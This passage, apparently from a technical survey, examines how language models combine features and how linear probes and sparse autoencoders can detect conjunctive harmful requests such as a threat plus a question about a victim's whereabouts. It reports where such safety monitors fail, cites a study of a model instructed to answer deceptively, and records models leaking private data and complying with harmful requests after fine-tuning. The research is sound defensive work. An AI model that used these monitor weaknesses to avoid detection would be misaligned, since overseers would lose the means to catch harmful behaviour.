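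People who replied proposed other explanations. Some XORs could be useful in themselves, since "not" reverses whether a statement is true. Early layers might also compute many combinations because they lack the information to select the ones later layers will need. If the same attention heads carry two features, the features may interfere, so that each is represented slightly differently when the other is present. A small but consistent difference is enough for an accurate probe. In one experiment with random networks, XOR was readable when the input contained many copies of each feature but not when it contained one, which supported a role for redundancy.

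If XORs are common, they could also mislead probes for the parts. Suppose a researcher trains a threat probe on prompts that never ask when someone can be found. In this training set, the threat and the XOR of threat and question always have the same value. If the model represents both equally strongly, the probe learns the sum of the two:

| Prompt | Threat | XOR | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
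| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat only | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Question only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The harmful prompt gets the same score as an innocent question. This problem seems milder in practice. A probe for truth that Marks trained on "Alice:" statements also worked on "Bob:" statements, though probes transferred less well from statements without "not" to statements with it. The problem is probably milder because XOR directions are weaker than the directions for individual features. The activations varied most along a direction for "not", and the name appeared in the third-strongest direction, but the XOR of the two became visible only after the sixth. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, so researchers who claim that a model stores a combination should also report how large the extra component is compared with the parts.

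### Computing millions of pairs with shared neurons

If a model routinely computes combinations of features, the number of possible pairs becomes a problem. A model with 10,000 features has 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 pairs, or about 50 million. The obvious way to compute the AND of features p and q is with a neuron that outputs ReLU(p + q − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This is exact for on/off features, but covering every pair would take about 50 million neurons.

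Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how to share neurons between pairs. The method relies on only a few features being active at once. It is easiest to follow with illustrative numbers, here 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons:

1. Connect each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1. If each connection has a probability of 5%, a neuron reads about 500 features.
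2. Give every neuron a bias of −1. It then outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active, 1 if two are active, and 2 if three are active.
3. To read a pair, such as the threat and the question, find the neurons that read both. There are about 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 25 of them.
4. Average their outputs. If both features are active, each of the 25 neurons outputs at least 1, so the average is at least 1.

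Errors come from unrelated features. If the threat and two unrelated features are active but the question is not, a neuron outputs the number of those unrelated features that it reads. The average is about 2 × 0.05 = 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from the output of 1 for a real combination. The average rises to 0.5 with ten unrelated features and to 1 with twenty, where it matches the output for a real combination.

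These figures are averages, and some of the 50 million pairs share far fewer than 25 neurons. To cover every pair, Hänni and colleagues set the connection probability to log²m/√n, for m features and n neurons. They prove that the number of neurons then needs to grow only as a power of log m, divided by the square of the permitted error. When the features are themselves in superposition, the required number grows roughly as √m. For circuits with many layers, it grows roughly as m^(2/3), because extra layers have to correct errors before they accumulate.

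The theorem shows that sharing neurons takes fewer of them than the obvious method once there are enough features, but it doesn't give a practical estimate for a model of a given size. The logarithm is raised to the eighth power, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this factor alone is about 25 billion for a million features. For 10,000 features it is about 970 million, nearly 20 times the number of neurons the obvious method needs.

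The construction also requires a linear readout to give a value close to 0 or 1 for each part. Hänni and colleagues prove that it is not always enough for a threshold to separate the examples with a part from those without it. When examples can lie arbitrarily close to the threshold, there are pairs of features whose AND no single MLP layer can make linearly readable. A half-serious threat combined with a vague question could create this difficulty for a model.

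### The limit on how many

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) uses a counting argument to derive a lower bound on the number of neurons needed. Suppose a network's parameters can be set to compute any list of M different ANDs, in any order. Each list needs its own parameter setting. Even a fixed set of M ANDs can be ordered in M! ways, and specifying one order takes roughly M log M bits. The parameters must therefore hold at least that many bits, up to a constant factor.

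A layer that connects n neurons to n neurons has n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network has a fixed number of layers, n must be at least about √(M log M) to compute M features, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. This limit still applies if the network gets a fixed share of the relevant inputs wrong, as long as that share is below half.

Ignoring constant factors, the lower limit for 50 million ANDs is about 36,000 neurons. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to it, using about √M log M neurons, or 180,000 here. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons and routes both inputs to that set. Features that take part in more than about 84 of the 50 million ANDs need separate treatment, because otherwise their signals would spread to almost all the neurons. A feature for wanting to hurt someone could easily exceed that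 number, since many kinds of request become dangerous when it is present.

Shi and colleagues point out that the limit of 36,000 applies to a network that must be able to compute any ordered list, whereas computing all pairs is one fixed task. A network built for one task can be smaller, so the example with 10,000 neurons does not break the limit.

Storing features takes far fewer resources than computing them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that about k² log m dimensions are enough to store m features so that a linear readout can recover each one, where k is the number active at once. This number of dimensions grows only logarithmically with the total number of features, but with the square of the number active at once. When the stored features are pairs, doubling the number of individual features active at once roughly quadruples the number of active pairs,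 which raises the number of dimensions in this guarantee about sixteenfold.

All these results depend most on the assumption of sparsity, that few features are active at once, and they assume more sparsity than researchers observe in language models. Adler and Shavit's main results assume that at most two input features are active. Allowing v active features multiplies the size of their construction by about v × 2^v × log m, and v × 2^v is 10,240 for ten features. Hänni and colleagues hold the number of active features fixed while the total grows. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had somewhat under 300 latents active on an average token, and 300 active features would make 44,850 pairs active at once. A real model can hardly compute every pair by these methods, but most pairs would be useless anyway. The combination of a threat and a question about someone's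 whereabouts is plausibly useful, because training a model to refuse such requests rewards it for computing that combination.

The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on which errors are permitted. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two standards for a single layer that computes logical functions of superposed features. One requires every output to be right with high probability, and the other requires the average number of wrong outputs to approach zero. The second can need more dimensions, because many outputs depend on the same readings and so tend to fail together. For example, if a layer wrongly detects a threat, it may also wrongly detect every combination that includes one. In a monitor that checks thousands of combinations, a rare misreading could therefore cause many false alarms at once.

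### What trained networks do

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained small networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 features. Most of these networks had 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs, with exactly three features active at a time. The features were not in superposition, so only neurons were scarce.

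The trained networks did share neurons, but not in the way Hänni and colleagues had proposed. Their design leaves most connections at zero, whereas in Newgas's networks every neuron read every feature and contributed to every output. Each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically around 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest. For any given pair, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features active, their outputs are:

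| Features active | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The readout adds the groups whose two weights are equal, subtracts the groups whose weights differ, and multiplies the result by 4. Other active features add noise, which averages out over the many neurons in each group. Newgas's approximate calculation gives an error variance that grows as s²/n, for s active features and n neurons. This error is smaller than the sparse design's when few features are active. Even when Newgas provided enough neurons to give each pair its own, the networks still spread the computation across all of them, so a researcher looking for a single "threat and question" neuron in such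 a network would not find one.

The circuit broke down as more features became active. When about ten or more of the 100 features were active, some networks did not compute AND, especially if they had no more neurons than features. They instead output roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two features, which is 0.4 when one is present and 0.8 when both are. Under similar conditions, a language model might also add the features in combinations that matter little to its training.

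The training objective can also determine whether features share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute a separate ReLU for each of 100 features. This task involves no ANDs, but it also has fewer neurons than functions to compute. With the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions well and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, it computed all 100 approximately. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

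### Readable without being used

A combination may be readable without any training. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes every pairwise AND readable, again assuming that few features are active. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights have opposite signs, much like the readout in Newgas's trained networks. This works because two weights of the same sign produce larger sums on average, and ReLU keeps the large positive ones. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the errors were larger by a constant factor, but the pattern was similar.

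Newgas's circuit offers another explanation for Marks's XORs. Its four groups of neurons can be combined to give any logical function of two features, so a network that computes ANDs makes XORs readable as a by-product. Reading XOR requires larger weights, up to about 13 compared with 4 for a single feature. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which would help explain why probes for single features still work on new data.

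The theorem is compatible with the XOR probe's failure on Marks's shuffled network. Hänni and colleagues build their readout from known weights in a layer as wide as necessary, while Marks's probe had to learn a readout from a few thousand examples. Shi and colleagues note that results of this kind don't guarantee that such a probe will succeed.

In the Alex example, a model could therefore contain a direction for "threat and question" that it never uses. If a probe finds the combination, the model may have learned to compute it to refuse, or the combination may be a by-product of mixing many features in the same neurons. Only a learned computation would explain a refusal, and telling the two apart requires changing the activation along that direction and checking whether the model's answer changes.

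## Testing with probes whether the combination can be read

Researchers have to find the direction for a combination before they can change an activation along it. They usually start with a linear probe, which takes little compute to fit but is easy to misinterpret. A probe can rank harmful requests almost perfectly above harmless ones and still block nearly every harmless request on a dangerous topic. Even a probe without these errors would not show that the model acts on the information the probe detects.

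### Fitting and testing a probe

For the Alex example, the work has four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token. The token has to come after both the threat and the question. Many researchers use the last token of the request.
2. Fit the probe on labelled examples. The simplest method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one and uses the difference as the weights. Logistic regression instead adjusts the weights until they predict the labels well.
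3. Set the threshold on separate examples, for instance at the score that 95% of the harmful ones exceed. The choice of layer needs separate data too, since the best of 30 layers on one dataset may owe its place partly to luck.
4. Apply the probe and threshold unchanged to new examples. Report how well the scores rank them and how many errors the threshold makes as two separate results.

Some researchers pool activations across tokens instead of choosing one token, for example by taking the largest value in each dimension over the whole request. For conjunctive harm, the pooled vector can contain traces of the threat from one sentence and of the question from the next, so a probe may detect both even if the model never combines them in one activation.

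The probe's training data matter as much as which token it reads. Broad data include harmful requests of every kind and ordinary instructions, so the two classes differ in topic, wording and intent, whereas matched data keep the topic the same and change what the user wants to do.

The last step requires two results because a probe can still rank requests well when its threshold fails. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fitted harmfulness probes on eight chat models, then applied them to 138 versions of these models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token before the answer, the probes still ranked requests well in every version, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. But many versions complied with harmful requests more often than before, and in these the original threshold missed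 a median of 39% of harmful requests. The scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones but mostly stayed above them, which hardly affects AUROC. At the last token of the request itself, the threshold missed at most 3%.

### Good ranking with a useless threshold

Schwarz found a larger gap by moving from broad to matched data. The probes used the difference between average activations, pooled by taking the maximum over tokens. Schwarz fitted them on 100 harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions, then chose the layer and the threshold on another 100 of each. The test data were 450 matched pairs in four sets. Language models drafted the pairs and Schwarz reviewed every one. Each pair contrasts a harmful action with legitimate work on the same topic, in a similar style. These are the results for the primary set of 70 pairs, with the threshold from the broad data:

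| Model | AUROC on broad data | AUROC on matched pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% |

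The probes ranked most pairs correctly, yet their thresholds blocked most of the harmless requests. For example, suppose a probe scores a harmful malware request 0.9 and its harmless partner 0.8, and scores a harmful lock-picking request 0.6 and its harmless partner 0.5. It ranks both pairs correctly. But the topic affects the score more than the action does, so the harmful lock-picking request scores below the harmless malware request. As a result, AUROC is only 0.75, and any threshold low enough to catch both harmful requests also blocks the harmless malware request.

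Better thresholds helped but still left many errors. When Schwarz chose thresholds on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest, the average of the two error rates (harmful requests missed and harmless requests blocked) was still 23 to 33%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the other three sets of pairs, the probes' ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones fell similarly, and the original thresholds blocked 47% to 100% of the harmless requests.

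Testing only on XSTest would have hidden all this. The same thresholds blocked at most 3 of its 250 prompts, which are safe but which models often refuse by mistake. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports that thresholds set on one dataset fail on another. Its probes flagged 29 to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful in an independent set.

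### Why the broad probes fail

A nonlinear classifier can represent a product of two parts directly, as can the polynomial probes that some misuse detectors use. To test whether a linear probe is too simple, Schwarz fitted two kinds of nonlinear classifier and logistic regression, which is linear, on the same broad data. All three blocked far fewer harmless requests, between 0 and 21%, but caught only 20 to 67% of the harmful ones. In all five models, logistic regression ranked the matched requests better than either nonlinear method. The extra flexibility didn't help, probably because topic and wording already separate the broad data almost perfectly, so a classifier can fit the data without learning how topic and action combine.

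Training on matched pairs had a much larger effect. Schwarz tried this on three of the models, and the new probes reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen, with an average error of 4 to 11%. On two other sets of pairs, their AUROC was still 0.930 to 0.982. Logistic regression again did at least as well as the nonlinear methods, so a weighted sum of the activations can capture the distinction. The comparison with the broad probes is imperfect because the new probes also read a different token position and, in most cases, a different layer.

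Matched labels may not be necessary. Schwarz built another probe from about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, none from the matched pairs. It corrected for how much the activations normally vary in each direction, and reached an AUROC of 0.945 to 0.974 on the 70 pairs. With a threshold set without the pairs, it caught 94 to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 16 to 26% of the harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but a filter that blocks a fifth of legitimate security researchers' requests would still be hard to use. The probe also caught fewer of the harmful requests on the other three sets.

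Results from text-only classifiers make the success of matched training harder to interpret. Two classifiers trained on broad data, using counts of words or short strings of letters, fell from AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, so the drop isn't specific to activation probes. When trained on matched pairs, the same classifiers reached about 0.95. Adding the activation probes' predictions to a text classifier did not measurably improve it in any of the three models. The matched probes may therefore be detecting systematic differences in wording between harmful and harmless requests. An automated judge agreed that the two requests in a pair had the same form only 72% of the time, so such differences could exist.

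At least one of the models can make the distinction itself. When Schwarz showed Qwen 2.5 32B both requests from 151 of the pairs and asked which was more harmful, it chose correctly in both orders for 144 pairs. The broad probe for this model reached an AUROC of 0.824 on the same pairs. The model's task is easier because it sees the two requests side by side, but the result suggests that a broad probe's errors don't come from the model being unable to tell the requests apart.

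For conjunctive harm, the main limitation is the design of the pairs. They keep the topic fixed and vary the action, so they cover only two of the four combinations of topic and action that a full test needs. Without the same actions on a harmless topic, we can't tell whether a probe combines topic with action or has only learned that some actions are suspicious. Schwarz's results therefore show that broad training is a poor way to find a combination, but not whether the models represent one.

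### A test where neither part predicts the label

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested the combination more directly by studying detectors that decide whether a described situation breaks a given rule. Their own probe had an AUROC of 0.952 on an existing benchmark. When they deleted the rule from every example and refitted the probe, it scored 0.955. The probe had learned to recognize situations that sound like violations, which it could do without the rule.

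They then wrote 200 groups of four examples that cross two rules with two situations. In one group, a bank may apply simplified checks to a dormant account below a certain balance, and the account in question holds $2,500:

| | Limit is $1,000 for retail accounts and $5,000 for institutional ones | Limits are the other way round |
|---|---|---|
| **Retail account** | Violation | Compliant |
| **Institutional account** | Compliant | Violation |

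Each rule appears once with each label, and so does each situation. This is the XOR pattern, so a detector that adds separate effects of the rule and the situation gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5 within each group.

The probe from the earlier benchmark scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on three models. Probes trained on the crossed examples also failed on the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, but reached 0.616 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.670 on Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 8B, the best probe classified all four examples correctly in 11% of groups, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

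An earlier version of the test left out some of the cells by keeping one situation fixed and changing only the rule, from permissive to prohibitive. A logistic probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.943 on these pairs, compared with 0.616 on the crossed groups. The probe could succeed on the earlier pairs just by recognizing whether the rule sounded permissive. The crossed groups also require the model to compare numbers, which may explain some of the difference.

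A low score like this could mean that the model didn't compute the combination, or that it did but the probe couldn't read it. Sadhu and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 8B for a verdict. When it had to answer with a single token, its AUROC was 0.507. When it could reason in writing first, its AUROC was 0.849 on a sample of 40 groups, and it got all four examples right in 74% of the groups. The model probably hadn't worked out the answer before reasoning in writing, which would leave little for the probe to read. Combining a threat with a question about someone's hours needs no arithmetic, so a model may well do it without writing anything down.

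Researchers could run the same kind of test on the Alex prompts by training a second probe to flag prompts that contain exactly one part, as Marks did with XORs. If the probe for both parts succeeds but the second probe fails, the result shows only that information about each part is available at that token. If the second probe also succeeds on new people and new wordings, the activation contains something that depends on the combination.

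### Privacy norms and the behaviour they should control

Wang and colleagues tried to connect what a probe reads with how a model behaves. They studied contextual integrity, a natural place to look for combinations because it judges a disclosure by how its parameters fit together. They concentrated on the type of information, the recipient and the terms on which the information is shared. They left out the sender and the person the information is about because, in their view, these identify who is involved without directly deciding whether a disclosure is appropriate.

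For their main probes, the researchers wrote 500 pairs of appropriate and inappropriate disclosures. Each prompt described a disclosure and ended with an unfinished sentence about whether it was acceptable, and the researchers recorded the model's activation at the last token. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the differences between the two activations in each pair. On an existing privacy benchmark called ConfAIde, the first component had an AUROC of only 0.43, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The first three components reached 0.77, and using five or ten gave no improvement over three. A logistic probe trained on the pairs reached 0.84.

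The low score for one component is weak evidence for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that no single direction captures privacy norms. A logistic probe also scores each activation along a single direction, and it did better than three components. The problem was their method of finding the direction. As they describe it, the method subtracts the average difference before looking for components. This removes the shift that all the pairs share, which is the most promising signal of whether a disclosure is appropriate, and leaves mostly the ways the pairs differ from one another.

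Their evidence for separate subspaces comes from the experiment described earlier, which varied one parameter at a time. The near-perfect accuracy for each parameter is weak evidence, because the method fitted each subspace on all 500 examples for that parameter, including those it later used for testing. An activation of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, and with so many more numbers than examples, the method could separate almost any labels, even random ones. A second check is more convincing: the main directions for the three parameters were less alike than directions from random groups of the same prompts, though only barely in one of the four models. The prompts state each parameter in words, so it would be surprising if the models did not represent them. But varying one parameter at a time can't show how the parameters combine.

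The 500 pairs can't reveal it either, because they change the recipient and the terms together. In one pair, a doctor discusses a diagnosis with a specialist to plan treatment, or with friends at a dinner party to make conversation. There is no case where the doctor mentions it to the specialist in casual conversation, or to friends who are helping to plan treatment. Without those cases, a probe could succeed by raising its score a little for the friends and a little for the dinner party.

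In the role-play scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B leaked private information 42.5% of the time. In one scenario, the model plays a character whose friend has confided an eating disorder and asked for secrecy. A colleague asks what is wrong with the friend. On a harder part of ConfAIde, the four models leaked in 24 to 39% of cases. The researchers call this a gap between awareness and behaviour because the models leaked even though a probe could read the norm almost perfectly.

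However, the probe and the role-play used different prompts. The probe's prompts requested a privacy judgement and ended just where the model was about to give one. The role-play included no such request. A model could compute the norm in response to a request but not during a conversation. To show that the information was present but unused, researchers would need to run the probe on the role-play prompts and find the right verdict just before the model leaked private information.

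The steering experiments have a similar weakness. The 89% fall in leakage mentioned earlier, from 24.1% to 2.6%, was on ConfAIde, where Wang and colleagues added the directions for all three parameters to the activations in five layers. Adding any one direction alone at the same strength raised leakage to between 53% and 63%. On their own scenarios, at twice the strength, each direction alone reduced leakage from 42.5% to between 18.5% and 27.5%, and all three together reduced it to either 0.5% or 5% (the paper gives both figures). How the directions interact therefore depends on the dataset.

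Adding three directions also moves the activation further than adding one, about 1.7 times as far if the directions are perpendicular. At the strength that produced the 2.6% result, the model's average helpfulness on ordinary instructions fell from 4.58 to 1.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. At twice that strength, its answers got the lowest possible score for coherence. A model that can barely answer will often leak less for that reason alone. This damage doesn't fully explain the fall in leakage, because steering along a single overall privacy direction damaged answers about as badly at the higher strength and still left 21.9% leakage on ConfAIde. But steering changes the activation in the same way for every prompt, whatever the recipient or the information, so a fall in leakage doesn't show that the model has a component for the combination.

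### From readable to used

Cao and colleagues provide a cleaner example of readable information that doesn't control behaviour, because they measured readability and behaviour on the same requests. One of their retrained models complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Yet at the last token of the request, the original probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well in this model as it had before the retraining. It did so in all 138 models, with an AUROC of at least 0.9987. These scores are high partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other collections, even the original models' probes scored between 0.83 and 0.96.

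The probes at the last token before the answer followed behaviour much more closely. On a scale where the original model's average harmless request is 0 and its average harmful request is 1, harmful requests that the retrained models refused had a median score of 0.62, and those they answered had a median of 0.39. This correlation doesn't show that the lower score causes the compliance, because some other change in the model could cause both.

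Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what information it uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) did this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using small models that complete strings of nested brackets. To close a bracket correctly, the model has to find the most recent one that is still open. A probe could also read the number of open brackets, called the depth, but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about 1 point.

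Those models had only two layers and needed only one earlier token. Sharma and colleagues caution that the gap between what a probe can read and what the model uses may be smaller in tasks that combine several variables, as the Alex example does. Further tests suggested that the depth direction helps the attention find the right bracket. Information that has no effect at one point in the model may already have been used at an earlier point.

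A probe can also mix information the model uses with information it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and studied a probe for truth. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into latents, then ranked the latents once by how closely they matched the probe's direction and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 2 of the top 16 latents appeared on both lists. Removing 16 latents that ranked highly on wider versions of both lists changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing latents that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. On questions not used for the ranking, the difference was smaller, with 12% of answers changing when shared latents were removed and 8.5% when probe-only latents were removed.

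In the Alex example, removing the probe's direction would be the wrong test, because a probe for the combination gives weight to both the threat and the question. Removing its direction weakens both, so a model that merely adds them might also stop refusing. A better candidate is the direction obtained by applying the interaction contrast to the average activations of the four cells. After removing it, researchers should check that separate probes can still read the threat and the question, and that the answers to the three harmless prompts stay the same. If the model now tells the user when Alex leaves work, and removing a random direction of the same size has no such effect, that is good evidence that the refusal depended on the combination.

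## Searching for the combination in a sparse autoencoder

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder learns its latents before anyone writes the test prompts. If one of those latents is active for a threat followed by a question about the victim's hours, but not for either part alone, the wording of those prompts can't have shaped it. Whether such a latent exists depends on how training treats features that occur together and on how rare the combination is.

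### The search

For the Alex example, the search has four steps:

1. Run prompts from all four cells through the model, with many names and wordings. Record the strength of every latent at the last tokens of the question, where one activation can hold information about both parts.
2. Calculate the interaction contrast for each latent's average strength. A latent for the combination should be near zero in the three harmless cells and clearly active in the harmful one.
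3. Repeat this with new people and wordings, and include prompts that threaten one person and ask about another. Keep only the latents that still show the pattern.
4. Ablate each remaining latent, which means setting its strength to zero while the model processes the prompt. Check whether the model now tells the user when Alex leaves work.

The third step is necessary because an SAE has so many latents. Suppose it has 65,536 and the test has five groups of four prompts. In the worst case, every latent is active at random on a quarter of the prompts. The chance that a given latent is active on all five harmful prompts and none of the 15 harmless ones is then 0.25⁵ × 0.75¹⁵, or about 1 in 77,000, so the search would produce roughly one false match. With ten groups, the expected number of false matches falls to about 1 in 90,000. But real latents respond to wording, so repeating one sentence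 pattern ten times gives much less protection than it would if latents were active at random.

An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing an activation with its reconstruction during ablation could change the model's answer by itself. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) avoids this by adding the reconstruction error back, so that only the ablated latent changes. Examining only the most active latents can also miss important ones. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, the latent for California had one of the five largest effects on the answer but was only the 97th most active on the prompt.

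An SAE's encoder can compute an AND by itself, so a latent that passes the first three steps doesn't yet show that the model represents the combination. Suppose the model's activation contains only the parts, as pu + qv, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors. A latent with strength ReLU(p + q − 1) is still active only when both parts are present.

The direction of that latent is the sum of u and v, so ablating it weakens both parts at once, the same drawback as removing a probe's direction. A better test is to remove the components along u and v from the latent's direction and ablate only what remains. If the refusal still stops, it depends on something in the latent beyond u and v.

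### Why sparsity favours composed latents

SAE training favors latents for combinations even when the model has no direction for them. Suppose both parts are present with strength 1, so that the activation is u + v. Two separate latents reconstruct it with strength 1 each, which adds 2 to the L1 penalty (proportional to the sum of the strengths). A composed latent along u + v reconstructs it equally well but adds only √2 ≈ 1.41, the length of u + v. Training similarly favors composed latents in an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents, because a composed latent takes up one place instead of two.

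To make this saving, the SAE needs three latents instead of two: one for the threat without the question, one for the question without the threat, and one for both. If the dictionary is full, the third latent has to replace a latent for some other feature. Let c be the frequency with which the first two features occur together, r the frequency of the other feature, and λ the weight of the penalty. The composed latent lowers the penalty by 0.59λ each time the pair occurs. Each time the other feature occurs, the SAE fails to reconstruct it, which adds a squared error of 1 but saves a penalty of λ. The replacement therefore lowers the total loss if:

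0.59λc > (1 − λ)r

With λ = 0.1, the pair has to be more than about 15 times as common as the other feature to displace it, so common combinations can displace rare features. A threat followed by a question about the victim's hours is rare, so its latent is more likely to be displaced than to displace another.

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, showed that training produces composed latents. Their artificial data had two sets of two features, comparable to two colours and two shapes, and each example combined one feature from each set. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, and the researchers trained SAEs on the compressed activations. When the two features in an example always had equal strengths, all five SAEs in the main comparison learned composed latents, and only one also found a single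 true feature. When the strengths varied independently, SAEs almost always learned composed latents.

Changing the learning rate or the weight of the penalty did not reliably help, and neither did an extra penalty on latents whose directions overlapped. When the researchers changed the data so that 75% of examples contained just one feature, more SAEs found true features, but many still learned combinations.

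This design favours composed latents more than usual because it has four features and four possible pairs, so an SAE can represent every pair without extra latents. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there would be 200 features but 10,000 pairs, and each pair would be 100 times rarer than each feature. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to learn the individual features in such cases, though they are less sure about two features that nearly always occur together. Threats and questions about people's hours mostly occur separately, so this experiment is weak evidence that an SAE would learn a latent for their combination.

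### Latents that switch off unexpectedly

Composed latents also make the latents for their parts less reliable. Chanin and colleagues studied pairs of features in which one, the child, never occurs without the other, the parent. For example, the word "short" (the child) always starts with S (the parent). In what they call *feature absorption*, the child's latent takes over the parent's direction, and the parent's latent stops responding whenever the child is present.

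They first produced absorption in artificial data with four perpendicular features and an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of examples and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one. The rarer feature's latent learned the sum of both directions, and the common feature's latent became inactive whenever the rarer feature was present.

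A short proof explains why. Let δ measure absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. When both features are present, the parent's latent has a strength of 1 − δ. The child's latent has a strength of 1 and a direction equal to the child plus δ times the parent. The reconstruction is:

(1 − δ) × parent + child + δ × parent = parent + child

This is exact for every value of δ, but the sum of the strengths is 2 − δ, so more absorption always lowers the penalty. The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than 1. If every direction must have length 1, the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ rises from 0 to 1, from 2 to 1.41, the penalty for a composed latent.

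The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to represent words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could read its first letter. A latent for "short" was active instead. Its direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the probe's direction from it. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

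A combination always has its parts as parents, since a threat and a question can't occur together unless each is present. With complete absorption, the latents in the Alex example would have these strengths:

| Prompt | Threat latent | Question latent | Composed latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Threat only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Question only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

A monitor that requires the threat and question latents to be active together would miss the only harmful case. A search should therefore also look for latents that switch off in that case. It should compare activation strengths, since absorption may be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength in artificial data, the parent's latent stayed active alongside the child's, at about a fifth of its usual strength.

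Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, doubt that parent-child relationships between latents explain most absorption in practice. They compared the sets of tokens on which latents were active in SAEs for the same model. In 99.99% of cases, neither the absorbing latent's tokens nor the parent latent's tokens were a subset of the other's, and half of the absorbing latent's tokens did not start with the letter in question. One latent that took over many words from an "S" latent responded to the fragment "st", including in the middle of a word. On this view, latents with overlapping meanings divide the examples between them. A threat latent might switch off because a latent for angry complaints about colleagues is active instead, whether or not the user asks about Alex's hours.

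### Adding a word changes many latents

The four-cell search is simplest if adding one part leaves the latents for the other part unchanged. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested this idea with 200 series of harmless phrases. Each series starts with a noun and adds as many as five adjectives, as in "This is a shovel", then "This is a yellow shovel". If an SAE's active latents are a list of the concepts present, the latents for the shovel should stay active in the second phrase, and some for the colour should also become active.

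The researchers measured the *lost-latent rate* at the noun's tokens, which is the share of latents active on the noun alone that become inactive when the adjectives are added. For example, if 50 latents are active on "shovel" and 20 of them are inactive on the same word in "yellow shovel", the rate is 40%. In models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, the rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with each adjective, usually most with the first, and was often higher in later layers.

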